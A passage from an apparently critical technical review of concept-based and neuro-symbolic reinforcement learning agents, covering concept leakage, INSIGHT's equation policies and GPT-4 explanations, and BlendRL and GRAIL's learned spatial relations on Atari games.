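This is leakage, and it can be measured in bits. If "up" and "down" are equally likely at every height, the true height carries 0 bits of information about the right move and the predicted height carries 1 bit. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as a predicted concept carrying more information about the answer than the true concept does. In inter-concept leakage, the extra information is about another concept, as when the digits of the ball's predicted height reveal the position of the enemy's paddle.

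Joint training encourages leakage because any change to g that improves the action raises reward, even if it changes what the concept means. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites work from 2021 in which joint training produced substantial leakage even after the researchers explicitly decorrelated the concepts. Staged training removes this incentive, but f can still learn to use any pattern in g's errors.

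Leakage undermines the two main benefits of a bottleneck, intervention and pruning. If an engineer replaces 116.02 with the true value of 116, the information hidden in the extra 0.02 is lost and the agent may move the wrong way. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes the same danger in classifiers, where correcting a leaky model's concepts can lower its accuracy. Pruning the enemy's height from the concept layer also fails, because g still receives the screen and can encode the enemy's position in the ball's height. The agent could keep following the enemy with no sign of this in its list of concepts. In SCoBots, by contrast, the agent can't use an object that has been deleted from the list.

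*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage can be difficult to detect because it doesn't directly harm performance.

### Closing the gaps

A residual channel lets f read unnamed information directly, so leakage does not require hidden digits. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in image classifiers in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. On the bird images, a model with an unrestricted residual was 79% accurate. When they replaced its concept values with those from a randomly chosen image, it was still 75% accurate, so it had hardly used the concepts. A classifier without a residual fell to 2% in the same test.

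They then tried to stop the residual from repeating the concepts. With whitening, which rescales the values so that they are uncorrelated, the model was still 60% accurate when given random concepts. Minimising mutual information, which also captures dependence that correlation misses, lowered this to 19%, but also reduced normal accuracy by 3 percentage points. Both models were 96% accurate when given correct concepts, so testing only with correct concepts would have hidden the difference. The tag-playing agents with a residual had used whitening, so their residual may also have duplicated some of the concepts.

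Other remedies restrict the concept values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses hard concepts, which pass only a yes or no to f instead of a graded value. In Pong, the equivalent is rounding the ball's height to a whole pixel, which deletes the hidden digits. LICORICE similarly passes on only the most probable category for its discrete concepts. Rounding isn't complete protection under joint training, because g could still output 117 instead of 116 to convey extra information, but that would increase the concept loss much more than using the hidden digits.

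The same paper describes a more general approach, the information bottleneck, which aims for a representation that keeps all the information about the concept and nothing else. It also warns that representing each concept by a list of numbers instead of one tends to increase leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports results consistent with this warning. The model with such lists scored 0.098 on a measure of task leakage, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. But a third model scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score is reassuring only if the model's decision depends on its concepts. These figures come from a single training run per model.

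Another option is to remove the reason for leakage. In the Pong example, adding the paddle's height as a concept would make the hidden digits unnecessary. If nobody can name the missing information, a residual can carry it, provided that it carries nothing else. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states that the residual should contain all the task information that the concepts lack, and that the information about each known concept should stay in that concept's own value.

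### No measurement in agents

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of leakage in a reinforcement learning policy. The experiments above used image classifiers or synthetic data. According to Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, an earlier paper, *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), did reduce the mutual information between concepts and residual in multi-agent policies and reported higher rewards. It left a fuller comparison with whitening and plain bottlenecks to future work. Joint losses are still used for agents. For example, *Escaping Local Views* (2026) adds a concept-learning loss to the usual loss for teams of agents.

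The interventions on the tag-playing agents come closest to a test for leakage. Supplying correct values for all concepts raised the concepts-only policy's win rate from 0.83 to 0.84 with two players per side and from 0.78 to 0.86 with five. Heavy leakage would probably have lowered the win rate. But correcting only the distances and angles with two players per side lowered it to 0.78. This drop could be due to leakage, inconsistency between corrected and uncorrected values, or chance.

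Ye and colleagues' intervention test is less informative about leakage. They corrupted the concept values, then restored the true ones one concept at a time, and the reward recovered. This shows that f responds sensibly to true values, but LICORICE was already unlikely to leak much because it never trains g on reward. The jointly trained agents they used as a baseline would be better subjects for a leakage test. In Atari games, researchers could replace every predicted concept in such an agent with OCAtari's true value and see whether the score falls.

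## Letting reward correct the object coordinates

DINSA freezes its detector before the agent learns to play. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced INSIGHT, an agent that keeps training the network that locates objects while it learns its policy. The policy is a set of equations over the objects' coordinates.

Earlier systems froze the detector partly because it was slow. In Pong, an agent using SPACE needed 50 milliseconds per step, or about 139 hours for 10 million steps. INSIGHT needs 2 milliseconds, or less than 6 hours, because its detector is a small network trained to copy two large vision models.

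### Labels from general-purpose vision models

Luo and colleagues first train an ordinary image-based agent for 10 million steps and record 10,000 consecutive frames near the end of its training. FastSAM, a model that outlines objects in any image, marks the objects in the first frame. DeAOT, a tracking model, follows them through the remaining frames, while FastSAM checks every tenth frame for new objects. DeAOT then tracks all the objects again from the first frame to the last, so that each keeps the same number throughout.

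The small network takes the last four frames in greyscale, at 84 by 84 pixels. For up to 256 numbered objects, it predicts whether the object is present, where its centre is and how large it is. Two coordinates for 256 objects in four frames make 2,048 numbers. The network minimises

L_cnn = L_exist + L_coor + L_size

where L_coor is the average absolute error in the coordinates, as a fraction of the screen, and counts only objects that are present. L_exist gives extra weight to rare objects, such as the torpedoes in BeamRider.

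Nobody has to label the frames, but recording them requires a fully trained agent, which doubles the amount of play. In return, the frames show the states a good player reaches.

The quality of the labels varies by game. Measured against OCAtari's object lists, their F-score was 97.5% in Pong and 86.5% in Space Invaders, but only 46.5% in MsPacman. In MsPacman, the vision models detected 98% of the real objects, but about 70% of their boxes matched nothing on OCAtari's list. The objects also have numbers instead of names, so a person has to work out which number refers to the ball before reading the policy.

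### How reward reaches a coordinate

INSIGHT trains two policies at once. A neural policy plays the game using the detector's hidden features rather than its coordinates. The second policy, made up of equations, uses only the coordinates and learns to imitate the neural one. Luo and colleagues introduced this method, which they call neural guidance, because short equations can't represent every policy an agent might try while exploring. With guidance, the equations only need to approximate the policy the neural network eventually learns.

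The full loss is

L = L_PPO + L_NG + λ_reg · L_reg + λ_cnn · L_cnn

L_PPO trains the neural policy on reward. L_NG is the imitation loss, which is large when the equations assign a low probability to the neural policy's actions. L_reg keeps the equations short, and L_cnn, with a weight of 2, keeps the coordinates close to the vision models' labels. INSIGHT makes several passes over each batch, using only L_PPO until the last pass and the full loss on that one, because applying the other terms more often lowered performance.

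Reward therefore affects the coordinates only indirectly, by changing the hidden features from which the detector computes them and the policy that the equations imitate. The imitation loss, however, passes through the coordinates, so a coordinate can shift if that helps the equations copy an action. This creates the same incentive for leakage as Koh and colleagues' joint training.

### Equations in place of a network

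The equations come from an equation learner, or EQL, a small network whose units compute familiar mathematical functions. It forms weighted sums of the coordinates, then squares some, cubes others, multiplies or adds some in pairs, passes some on unchanged, and includes constants. The single hidden layer contains four copies of each of these six functions. The output layer combines the results into one number per action, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the action more probable.

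L_reg penalises each weight by roughly the square root of its size. For small weights, this penalty is large relative to their size, so it pushes many of them to zero and their terms disappear. The remaining expression can be multiplied out into a polynomial.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *INSIGHT*, the first version of the paper, print the equations for a Pong agent. Two of Pong's six actions move the paddle up, so "up" has two logits. The shorter one is

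up₁ = 1.1 + 0.23a₁² + 0.59a₁a₂ + 0.40a₂² + 0.11a₂ − 1.5a₄² − 3.6a₄ + 0.068e₃

Here a₁ to a₄ are the heights of the agent's paddle in the last four frames, with a₄ the current one, and e₃ is the height of the enemy's paddle one step ago. Heights run from 0 at the top of the screen to 1 at the bottom.

The agent favours "up" if its paddle was low two or three steps ago and is high now, so it tends to keep moving up once it has started. The enemy's paddle changes the logit by at most 0.068, and the ball doesn't affect it.

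### Readable terms, puzzling policy

That equation has 8 terms, but the six equations together have just over 100. Most of the terms are products, such as the paddle's height two steps ago times the enemy's height three steps ago. The vertical distance between the ball and the paddle, which a SCoBots tree can test directly, is not a named quantity. An EQL can compute this distance by giving the two coordinates opposite weights, but the reader has to spot it among the other terms.

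A quick check of the equations shows that no ball coordinate has a coefficient larger than 0.15, while the paddle's current height has one of −8.2. Taken at face value, the equations imply that the ball has almost no effect on this policy's actions.

A bigger problem is that the agent probably isn't following the strategy that the variable names suggest. Suppose both paddles are still, and the ball and the enemy's paddle are halfway down the screen. The printed equations give "up" a probability of about 71% if the agent's paddle is at the very top, but 8% if it is at the very bottom, where moving up would make sense. An agent that played this way would be unlikely to average 20.9 out of 21 in Pong, as INSIGHT did.

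One state that Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4 to explain seems to contain coordinate errors. The agent's paddle has a vertical coordinate of 1.0 in three frames and 0.0 in the fourth, as if it had jumped from the bottom of the screen to the top in one step. The ball's vertical coordinate goes from 0.90 to 0.56, 0.47 and 0.73, although a ball in Pong doesn't turn around in mid-screen. With these inputs, the equations give "up" a probability of 99.8%. Changing only the last paddle coordinate from 0.0 to 1.0 lowers it to about 20%.

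In this state, the "paddle height" works more like a switch for moving up than a position. Leakage could explain this, but so could a detection error or a mislabelled variable, and one state isn't enough to tell how often it happens. Comparing the readings with OCAtari's true positions while the agent plays would help determine whether leakage is the cause.

### Scores on Atari and in a driving simulator

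Luo and colleagues trained each agent three times per game, for 10 million steps each time. The image-based network has the same architecture as INSIGHT but is not trained on the vision models' labels. The coordinate network trains its detector as INSIGHT does, but its neural policy acts on the predicted coordinates. "Best earlier method" is the highest score among four methods that learn programs, equations or logical rules.

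| Game | INSIGHT | Image-based network | Coordinate network | Best earlier method | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| BeamRider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,614 | 1,342 | 5,775 |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 934 | 41 | 310 |
| Qbert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,269 | 770 | 13,455 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 718 | 1,001 | 1,652 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,411 | 724 | 20,182 |
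| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 357 | 13 | 32 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 32.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| MsPacman | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,257 | 2,937 | 15,693 |

INSIGHT does about as well as the image-based network overall, which is a strong result for a policy made of polynomials. Its leads in Enduro and Breakout are less impressive than they look, because the image-based network's scores in those games varied so much between runs that at least one run probably failed. A standard implementation of the same algorithm, from the CleanRL library, scored 1,007 in Enduro, where it beats INSIGHT, and 388 in Breakout, where INSIGHT leads only slightly.

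The comparison with earlier methods is also uneven. Luo and colleagues ran NUDGE with a rule template written for Asterix and adapted to the other games' actions, and took CGP's scores from its original 2018 paper. In MsPacman, the best earlier method was DSP, which searches for equations. It used the coordinates from INSIGHT's detector before any refinement by reward and came within 106 points of INSIGHT, a gap much smaller than the variation between DSP's own runs.

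Luo and colleagues also tested INSIGHT in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. These are the shares of successful drives:

| Training steps | INSIGHT | Image-based network | Coordinate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 2 million | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 5 million | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

INSIGHT learned faster, though by 5 million steps its lead was only slightly larger than the standard deviation of about 0.11. The result is encouraging because MetaDrive is closer to a realistic task than Atari is. But Luo and colleagues report no equations or coordinate errors for MetaDrive, so it is unclear which objects the driving policy used. Their published training command also turns on the "ego state" option, which suggests that the policy may receive the car's own state as well as the images.

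### Did reward improve the coordinates?

To isolate the effect of refinement, Luo and colleagues froze the detector after its initial training and trained only the policies. The frozen version scored lower than INSIGHT in all five games of their main comparison. They attribute INSIGHT's advantage to more accurate coordinates for the objects relevant to the policy. The table shows the average coordinate error as a percentage of the screen's width or height, first for the frozen detector and then for the refined one.

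| Game | Relevant objects, frozen → refined | All objects, frozen → refined |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.1 → 1.3 | 2.8 → 1.4 |
| BeamRider | 4.9 → 3.2 | 5.5 → 5.5 |
| Enduro | 12.2 → 6.7 | 12.7 → 13.5 |
| Qbert | 0.9 → 0.8 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| Space Invaders | 11.1 → 8.1 | 9.9 → 10.3 |
| Seaquest | 3.7 → 1.9 | 4.1 → 4.2 |
| Breakout | 2.5 → 5.4 | 4.5 → 7.3 |
| Freeway | 18.7 → 14.8 | 15.7 → 16.3 |
| MsPacman | 6.8 → 4.3 | 6.5 → 7.2 |

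The error for relevant objects fell in eight of the nine games, while the error for all objects rose in seven. On their project page, Luo and colleagues describe this as a general pattern, in which accuracy improves for the objects the policy uses and worsens for the rest. They don't discuss the exception, Breakout, where the error for relevant objects more than doubled. Yet they say that the ablation results for Breakout agree with those from the other games. If so, refinement can raise the score while making the coordinates less accurate.

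The choice of relevant objects also complicates the comparison. They select objects "identified as critical through symbolic regression", which appears to mean the ones that remain in the learned equations. They report no error on relevant objects for the coordinate network, which has no equations, so each agent probably has its own set. The refined and frozen agents may then be evaluated on different objects. Refinement could lower the error without improving a single coordinate if the equations stopped using badly tracked objects. Reporting both detectors' errors on the same objects would rule this out.

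The errors are also measured against the vision models' labels on recorded frames, not against true positions during play. In Pong, the average error is only about 1%, but it didn't reveal the paddle's apparent jump from one end of the screen to the other.

Even if the coordinates did become more accurate, that may not be why the scores rose. Freezing the detector also freezes the hidden features that the neural policy uses. Those features were trained only on object positions and sizes, so with a frozen detector the neural policy may have played worse and given the equations a weaker example to imitate. Luo and colleagues say that refinement lets the hidden layers pick up useful features that the initial training missed.

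A fairer test would freeze the coordinates but give the neural policy its own trainable image encoder. If the equations still did worse, the coordinates would be the likely cause. Replacing the refined coordinates with true positions during play, as in a test for leakage, would also help identify the cause. Luo and colleagues report neither test, so their results show that training the whole detector on reward helps, but not that better coordinates are the reason.

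Refinement adds less than a fifth to policy training time. Training the equations directly on reward, without guidance, lowered scores in three of the five games, and skipping the detector's initial training lowered them in four.

### GPT-4 as an interpreter

Few people can read a policy with a hundred terms, so Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 explain it. The prompt describes the game, the coordinate system and the equations, whose variables are named after objects. When they asked for an explanation directly, GPT-4 gave empty answers about the policy being complex. They then had it work in steps, first from coordinates to logits and then from logits to action probabilities, and required it to base its conclusions on the equations.

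To explain a single decision, GPT-4 also received the value and gradient of every coordinate. The gradient measures how much a small change in the coordinate would affect the log-probability of the chosen action. In the printed Pong state, the largest gradient for the enemy's paddle was about 16 times the largest for the ball. GPT-4 noted that the decision was more sensitive to the enemy than to the ball. Luo and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent was exploiting the enemy's fixed behaviour, and they note that SCoBots had shown a similar dependence.

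GPT-4 also made mistakes. It wrote that moving the paddle upwards makes "up" less likely, although part of the equation doesn't support this. It also got the paddle's motion wrong, an error Luo and colleagues attribute to fluctuating coordinates. In the first version of the paper, they said the explanations had no factual errors, though they also mentioned minor mistakes. They dropped the claim of no factual errors from the published version.

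The variable names could cause a mistake that is harder to catch. The prompt describes each variable as an object's position, so if the variable for the paddle's height has come to act as a switch, GPT-4 will still explain it as a height. The explanation might then misdescribe the agent even though it matches the equations.

Luo and colleagues showed examples but didn't measure how accurate the explanations are or whether they help people predict the agent's actions. They left quantitative evaluation to future work, so their claim that the explanations significantly reduce users' mental effort remains untested.

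### After INSIGHT

Several later papers cite INSIGHT, including *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) and *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026). None appears to repeat the refinement experiment or challenge its explanation.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their EQL can't express logical operations, such as "if the ball is approaching and the paddle is too low, move up". *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) describes a network that can express them and learns from reward. Its creators can translate the trained network into a logic program and, for policies that always choose the same action in a given state, edit the program and load it back into the network. They report that it performs on par with competing black-box methods.

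## Learning what "left of" means in each game

SCoBots and DINSA compute relations with functions that people wrote in advance. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) replaces these functions with small neural networks that learn from play what a relation has to mean in a particular game. A language model supplies a rough first definition of a relation such as "left of", and training then adjusts it based on reward. People don't have to write a new definition for every game, but a relation's meaning may change while its name stays the same. Rößler's master's thesis, *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes an earlier version of the method.

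### One phrase, three definitions

In Kangaroo, walking right leads to a ladder only if the player is on the ladder's platform, so "left of the ladder" is useful only if it also means "on the same platform". In Seaquest, the submarine moves freely through the water and can reach a diver to its right at any depth, so horizontal position is enough. In Skiing, flags that the skier has already passed no longer matter. "Left of the flags" has to mean left of a gate that is still ahead, with enough slope remaining to steer towards it.

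A logical rule such as "move right if the player is left of the ladder" needs something closer to a yes or no, so somebody has to decide where "left of" begins and ends. SCoBots avoid this problem because their concepts are distances, and they learn the thresholds during training.

### Rules mixed with a neural policy

GRAIL extends an agent that Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, built from two policies running side by side. A neural policy reads the screen image and handles quick reactions such as dodging. A logic policy applies weighted rules to the list of objects. These are three of its rules for Kangaroo, with the weights that training gave them:

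- **Up (0.73):** the player is on a ladder and on the same floor as the ladder.
- **Right (0.74):** the player is left of a ladder and on the same floor.
- **Left (0.72):** the player is right of a ladder and on the same floor.

Logicians call a condition such as "left of" a predicate. In BlendRL, each predicate has a valuation function, which takes the objects' properties and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how true the predicate is. The logic policy multiplies the truth values of a rule's conditions together with the rule's weight. If the rule fits several ladders, the policy uses roughly the highest result.

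Suppose "same floor" has a truth value of 0.9, "on ladder" 0.3 and "right of ladder" 0.8. With all weights at 1, "up" scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and "left" scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives "left" 61% if these are the only two actions. (The example in the BlendRL paper has the same numbers but names the second action "right", which doesn't match its own rules.)

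The weights can change the decision. With the Kangaroo weights, "left" still scores higher than "up", at 0.52 to 0.20. In Donkey Kong, another platform game with ladders, training gave the same rules weights of 0.88 for "up" and 0.18 for "left". With the same truth values, "up" would then score 0.24 and "left" 0.13, so the player would probably press up while still standing beside the ladder. A reader who looked only at the rules would predict the wrong move in Donkey Kong.

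BlendRL combines the two policies with a weight β between 0 and 1:

π(s) = β · π_neural(image) + (1 − β) · π_logic(objects)

A second set of rules determines β. In Kangaroo, control shifts to the neural policy when a monkey or coconut is near the player, and to the logic policy when the area around the player is empty. PPO trains both policies and the weights of all the rules together. An extra term in the loss rewards values of β near 0.5, which discourages the agent from relying on only one policy.

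The neural policy can act on anything in the image, so this is not a strict concept bottleneck. The policy resembles the residual channels of the tag-playing agents, except that people can see from β how much the agent relies on it.

BlendRL scored 12,619 in Kangaroo, compared with 3,058 for NUDGE, an earlier agent that used the same rules without a neural policy. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues also list a score of 790 for an image-based network, but that comparison is probably unfair. The SCoBots paper reports the same score from the ordinary game, whereas BlendRL played a version that had no falling coconuts, repeated the first level and started the player at random positions.

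### Trouble with ready-made definitions

The GRAIL paper attributes BlendRL's valuation functions to human experts, but according to the BlendRL paper, GPT-4o wrote them from prompts in which people explained how to play each game. The published code for "left of" in Kangaroo multiplies the horizontal test by a test for being on the ladder's level, so it already includes the special meaning this game requires.

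The published function for "close by" is readable but appears to be wrong. It computes the distance in pixels between two objects and applies the sigmoid function, which rises from 0.5 at zero towards 1. Two objects in the same place would be "close by" to degree 0.5, and objects 5 pixels apart to degree 0.99. As printed, the predicate is nearly always true and becomes truer with distance. The code that ran may have been different, but when Shindo, Rößler and colleagues plotted BlendRL's "close by enemy" for Seaquest, the map was almost uniform. An agent would get little help from such a predicate in deciding when danger is near.

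### A relation as a function of two numbers

GRAIL's valuation functions are small neural networks, one for each spatial predicate. The network for a relation between object 1, usually the player, and object 2 computes

v((x₁ − x₂)/W, (y₁ − y₂)/H)

where W and H are the width and height of the screen. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 1. Two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units, connect them.

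On a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, a player 40 pixels to the left of a ladder and level with it produces the inputs (−0.25, 0). If the player is also 48 pixels higher, the inputs are (−0.25, −0.23). In Kangaroo, "left of" should be close to 1 for the first pair and close to 0 for the second. In Seaquest, with a diver in place of the ladder, it should be close to 1 for both.

The network receives the offset between the objects instead of their positions, so the same network works for every ladder on the screen. It is also unusually easy to inspect, because a single heatmap can show its output for every possible input. Using the offset also limits leakage, since "left of the ladder" can't contain hidden information about a monkey whose position the network never receives.

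### Drafts from a language model

Reward alone trains these networks poorly because they start out random. The rules that use them therefore produce nearly random moves, and a kangaroo moving this way seldom reaches the top of the screen. GRAIL therefore first trains each network to imitate a short program, written by GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet, that takes the same offset and returns a truth value.

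A journal manuscript of the paper, also titled *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2025), includes one prompt and the resulting code. The question in the prompt, which names Kangaroo, is whether the player is left of a ladder and will reach it by going right. The code returns "true" if the horizontal offset is negative and the vertical offset is at most 8 (presumably pixels) in either direction. Although the paper describes the drafts as generic and independent of the game, this one already requires the player and the ladder to be on the same platform.

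During training, GRAIL compares each network v with its draft g on a grid of 49 by 49 offsets. The alignment loss is the average, over all predicates and all 2,401 grid points, of

−[g · ln v + (1 − g) · ln(1 − v)]

Where the draft returns 1, a network output of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this sum, and an output of 0.1 adds 2.30. The full loss is

L = L_BlendRL + c · (1 − κ · t/T) · L_CA

L_BlendRL is the loss for training the policy, L_CA is the alignment loss, t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. The constant c sets the initial weight of the alignment loss, and κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that weight falls during training. With c = 0.3, the weight falls from 0.3 at the start to 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end if κ = 1, and stays at 0.3 if κ = 0.

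The grid is coarse for a narrow definition like the one above. On a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, neighbouring grid points are 6.4 pixels apart horizontally and 8.4 vertically, so only the middle row lies within the draft's limit of 8 pixels. The draft is true at 24 of the 2,401 points. A network that returned 0.01 everywhere would have an alignment loss of about 0.06 for this predicate, compared with 0.69 for one that returned 0.5 everywhere. The network mainly learns where "left of" is false from this loss, and has to learn much of where it is true from reward.

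### Why training needs two stages

BlendRL trains everything at once except its valuation functions, which are fixed. Learning them too creates a circular dependency, because the agent can't learn which rules are useful until their predicates mean something, and it can only learn the predicates through the rules.

The arithmetic of a rule shows why. A rule with weight w and two conditions has the score

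w · v₁ · v₂

If training changes w slightly, the score changes in proportion to v₁ · v₂, so while both networks are random, a good or bad result is little evidence of the rule's value. If training changes v₁, the score changes in proportion to w · v₂. So if a useful rule happened to do badly early on and lost most of its weight, its predicates would get almost no training signal.

Shindo, Rößler and colleagues break the circle by training in two stages:

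1. **Learning the relations.** The rule weights stay fixed, and the neural policy is off. HackAtari removes all enemies, and the agent receives reward only for major achievements, such as reaching the joey in Kangaroo or rescuing six divers in Seaquest. This stage lasts 10 million steps.
2. **Playing the full game.** The valuation functions stay fixed, the enemies return, and a new neural policy and blending module learn from scratch for 60 million steps. Completing a level is worth 20 points and any other reward is worth 1.

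Reward can change the relations in the first stage, as in joint training, but they are frozen in the second. Freezing them prevents the smaller rewards of the full game, such as points for punching monkeys, from changing what "left of" means, but it also means the relations can't adapt to anything new that the full game requires.

### Without enemies, learned relations match fixed ones

The table shows average scores in the simplified games, from three training runs with 100 episodes each. Higher is better, so in Skiing the best score is the one closest to zero.

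| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based network | 1,045 | 453 | −5,492 |
| Rules, BlendRL's fixed functions | 3,683 | 983 | not reported |
| Rules, GPT-4o's drafts unchanged | 1,112 | 783 | −5,171 |
| Rules, Claude's drafts unchanged | 910 | 559 | −5,388 |
| Rules, learned relations, no alignment loss | 1,280 | 953 | −5,086 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's drafts | 3,540 | 874 | −5,253 |
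| GRAIL with Claude's drafts | 3,625 | 981 | −5,021 |

Kangaroo provides the best evidence for the method. The agent scored 910 with Claude's drafts alone, 1,280 with learning from reward alone, and 3,625 with both, almost as much as the 3,683 reported for the fixed functions. The GRAIL paper attributes that last score to the BlendRL paper, whose score tables don't contain it, so it is unclear exactly how the fixed-function agent was set up.

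The journal manuscript reports that GRAIL reached the joey 2.00 times per episode with either set of drafts, while the image-based network and the unchanged drafts reached it between 0.51 and 0.63 times. Both GRAIL averages are exactly 2.00, which suggests a ceiling, perhaps because episodes end after 3,000 steps.

In the other two games, the alignment loss made little difference. Learning without it scored 953 in Seaquest and −5,086 in Skiing, each between GRAIL's two results for that game. GPT-4o's drafts for Skiing did slightly better unchanged than after training. The alignment loss may help most when reward is rare. In Kangaroo, the player has to find several ladders in a row before earning any reward, whereas in Seaquest the submarine can collect a diver almost by accident. But rescuing six divers also takes many moves, so this explanation is only a guess.

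Shindo, Rößler and colleagues also tried four values of c and reported the best one for each case. This could slightly inflate GRAIL's scores, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than 2,000 points in Kangaroo.

The heatmaps show how training changed the drafts. In Kangaroo, GPT-4o's draft of "left of the ladder" covered nearly the full width of a floor but was too thin vertically, while Claude's covered nearly the full height but didn't extend far enough from the ladder. After training, both became horizontal bands that fit the platforms. In Skiing, the version trained from Claude's draft became a diagonal region above the flag, because a skier has to start steering before reaching the flag.

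### In the full game, points and goals part ways

After the enemies were put back, a high score no longer meant that the agent had done what the designers wanted. In this table, a goal means reaching the joey in Kangaroo or rescuing all six divers in Seaquest.

| Agent | Kangaroo score | Kangaroo goals per episode | Seaquest score | Seaquest goals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based network | 2,589 | 0.65 | 2,216 | 0.00 |
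| BlendRL | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0.00 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's drafts | 4,993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
| GRAIL with Claude's drafts | 8,155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's drafts earned the most points, but it reached the joey less than a quarter as often as BlendRL and hardly more often than the image-based network, which has no relations. Most of its points must have come from something else, probably from punching monkeys, which also kept SCoBots' unguided agents on the bottom floor.

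Shindo, Rößler and colleagues suggest that BlendRL's expert-written relations suit the goal of this game better. Yet without enemies, the agent had reached the joey twice per episode using its learned relations, and these stayed fixed afterwards, so they were still good enough for climbing. The enemies made climbing more dangerous, but BlendRL faced them too.

A more likely cause is "close by monkey", the predicate that determines when the neural policy takes over. It appears only in the blending rules. The first stage had no monkeys and no neural policy, so the network could only have learned the predicate's meaning from the draft, not from reward. If the predicate was true too often, the agent would have fought when it should have climbed. The GRAIL paper doesn't test this. One way would be to give the agent BlendRL's "close by" while keeping its own learned "left of".

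The paper's account of Seaquest adds to the doubt. It attributes the sideways stretch of the learned "close by enemy" to enemies entering from both sides of the screen. But the agent met no enemies until the second stage, when its valuation functions were supposedly frozen. Either the blending predicates kept learning, or the stretch has another cause.

In Seaquest, GRAIL was the only method that rescued six divers, which it did about once per episode, compared with 21 to 24 times without enemies. Its scores were well below the image-based network's. BlendRL scored more than five times GRAIL's best without completing any rescues. If BlendRL's "close by enemy" was nearly always true, as the uniform map suggests, the neural policy may have been in control most of the time and spent that time shooting. The BlendRL paper said that its agent used the logic policy to collect divers. That may still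 be true, because a submarine can collect some divers without ever rescuing all six at once.

BlendRL scored 5,925 in this version of Kangaroo, less than half the 12,619 in its original paper. The altered game and different rewards could explain the difference, but Shindo, Rößler and colleagues don't discuss it.

### When a relation drifts from its name

The learned relations were sometimes wrong. In some training runs on Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" and "right of the ladder" were true when the player was on a different platform from the ladder. "On the ladder" was true for a player on the top platform even when the ladder was lower down. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues suspect that the large reward for reaching the top caused this, and report that such errors usually appear when c is too small.

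These errors can persist because reward depends only on the result of a whole rule. Kangaroo's rule for moving right has two conditions, "left of the ladder" and "on the same level as the ladder", and multiplies their truth values. If the player is on another floor and "same level" is 0, the product is 0 whatever "left of" returns, so a mistake in "left of" doesn't change the agent's move and reward can't correct it. Two networks can also split a meaning between them differently without changing the result, since truth values of 0.9 and 0.5 give the same product as 0.5 and 0.9.

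Researchers who combine neural networks with logic call this a reasoning shortcut, in which rules produce the right answers from concepts with the wrong meanings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) treats it as part of the wider problem of how symbols get their meanings.

Reward does rule out some errors. An agent that earns reward is unlikely to have completely swapped "left" and "right", although the GRAIL paper warns that nothing in the learning process prevents this. The rules fix which action goes with which word, so if the networks for "left of the ladder" and "right of the ladder" were swapped, the kangaroo would walk away from every ladder and earn nothing. An agent that has yet to earn any reward could still start out with the two swapped.

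Training for reward tends to make "left of the ladder" true wherever moving right leads to more reward. This often matches being left of the ladder, but the two can differ. For example, a skier far above a flag and slightly to its left is literally left of it, but it may be too early to steer, so the learned relation could reasonably be false. Someone who read the rule "steer right if left of the flag" without seeing the heatmap would then wrongly expect the agent to steer right.

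The rule also explains less as training adapts its predicate to the game. "The agent moved right because it was left of the ladder" is informative if "left of" describes the agent's position regardless of which action is useful. If the network has instead learned to output "true" whenever moving right is useful, the explanation is close to "the agent moved right because moving right was useful."

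As training went on in Kangaroo, the agent reached more goals even as its alignment loss rose, meaning its relations moved away from the drafts. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues conclude that the drafts work best as a starting point, with strong guidance early on that fades later. Fading the guidance also made learning faster and less sensitive to the choice of c.

The two curves alone don't prove that moving away from the drafts caused the improvement, because goals tend to rise during training anyway and the fading penalty allows more disagreement with them. The unchanged drafts scored poorly, which is better evidence that they needed some change.

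The alignment loss therefore can't measure whether "left of" still means left. A low value means only that the network's output is close to the draft, which may be wrong. The value could be high because training corrected the draft, such as by widening the band to fit a platform, or because it introduced an error, such as including the floor above. For Kangaroo, the best check would be for people to mark the positions that count as left of each ladder and compare the network's output with their answers. The paper instead relies on heatmaps, mostly from the best training run, though it reports similar patterns in the others.

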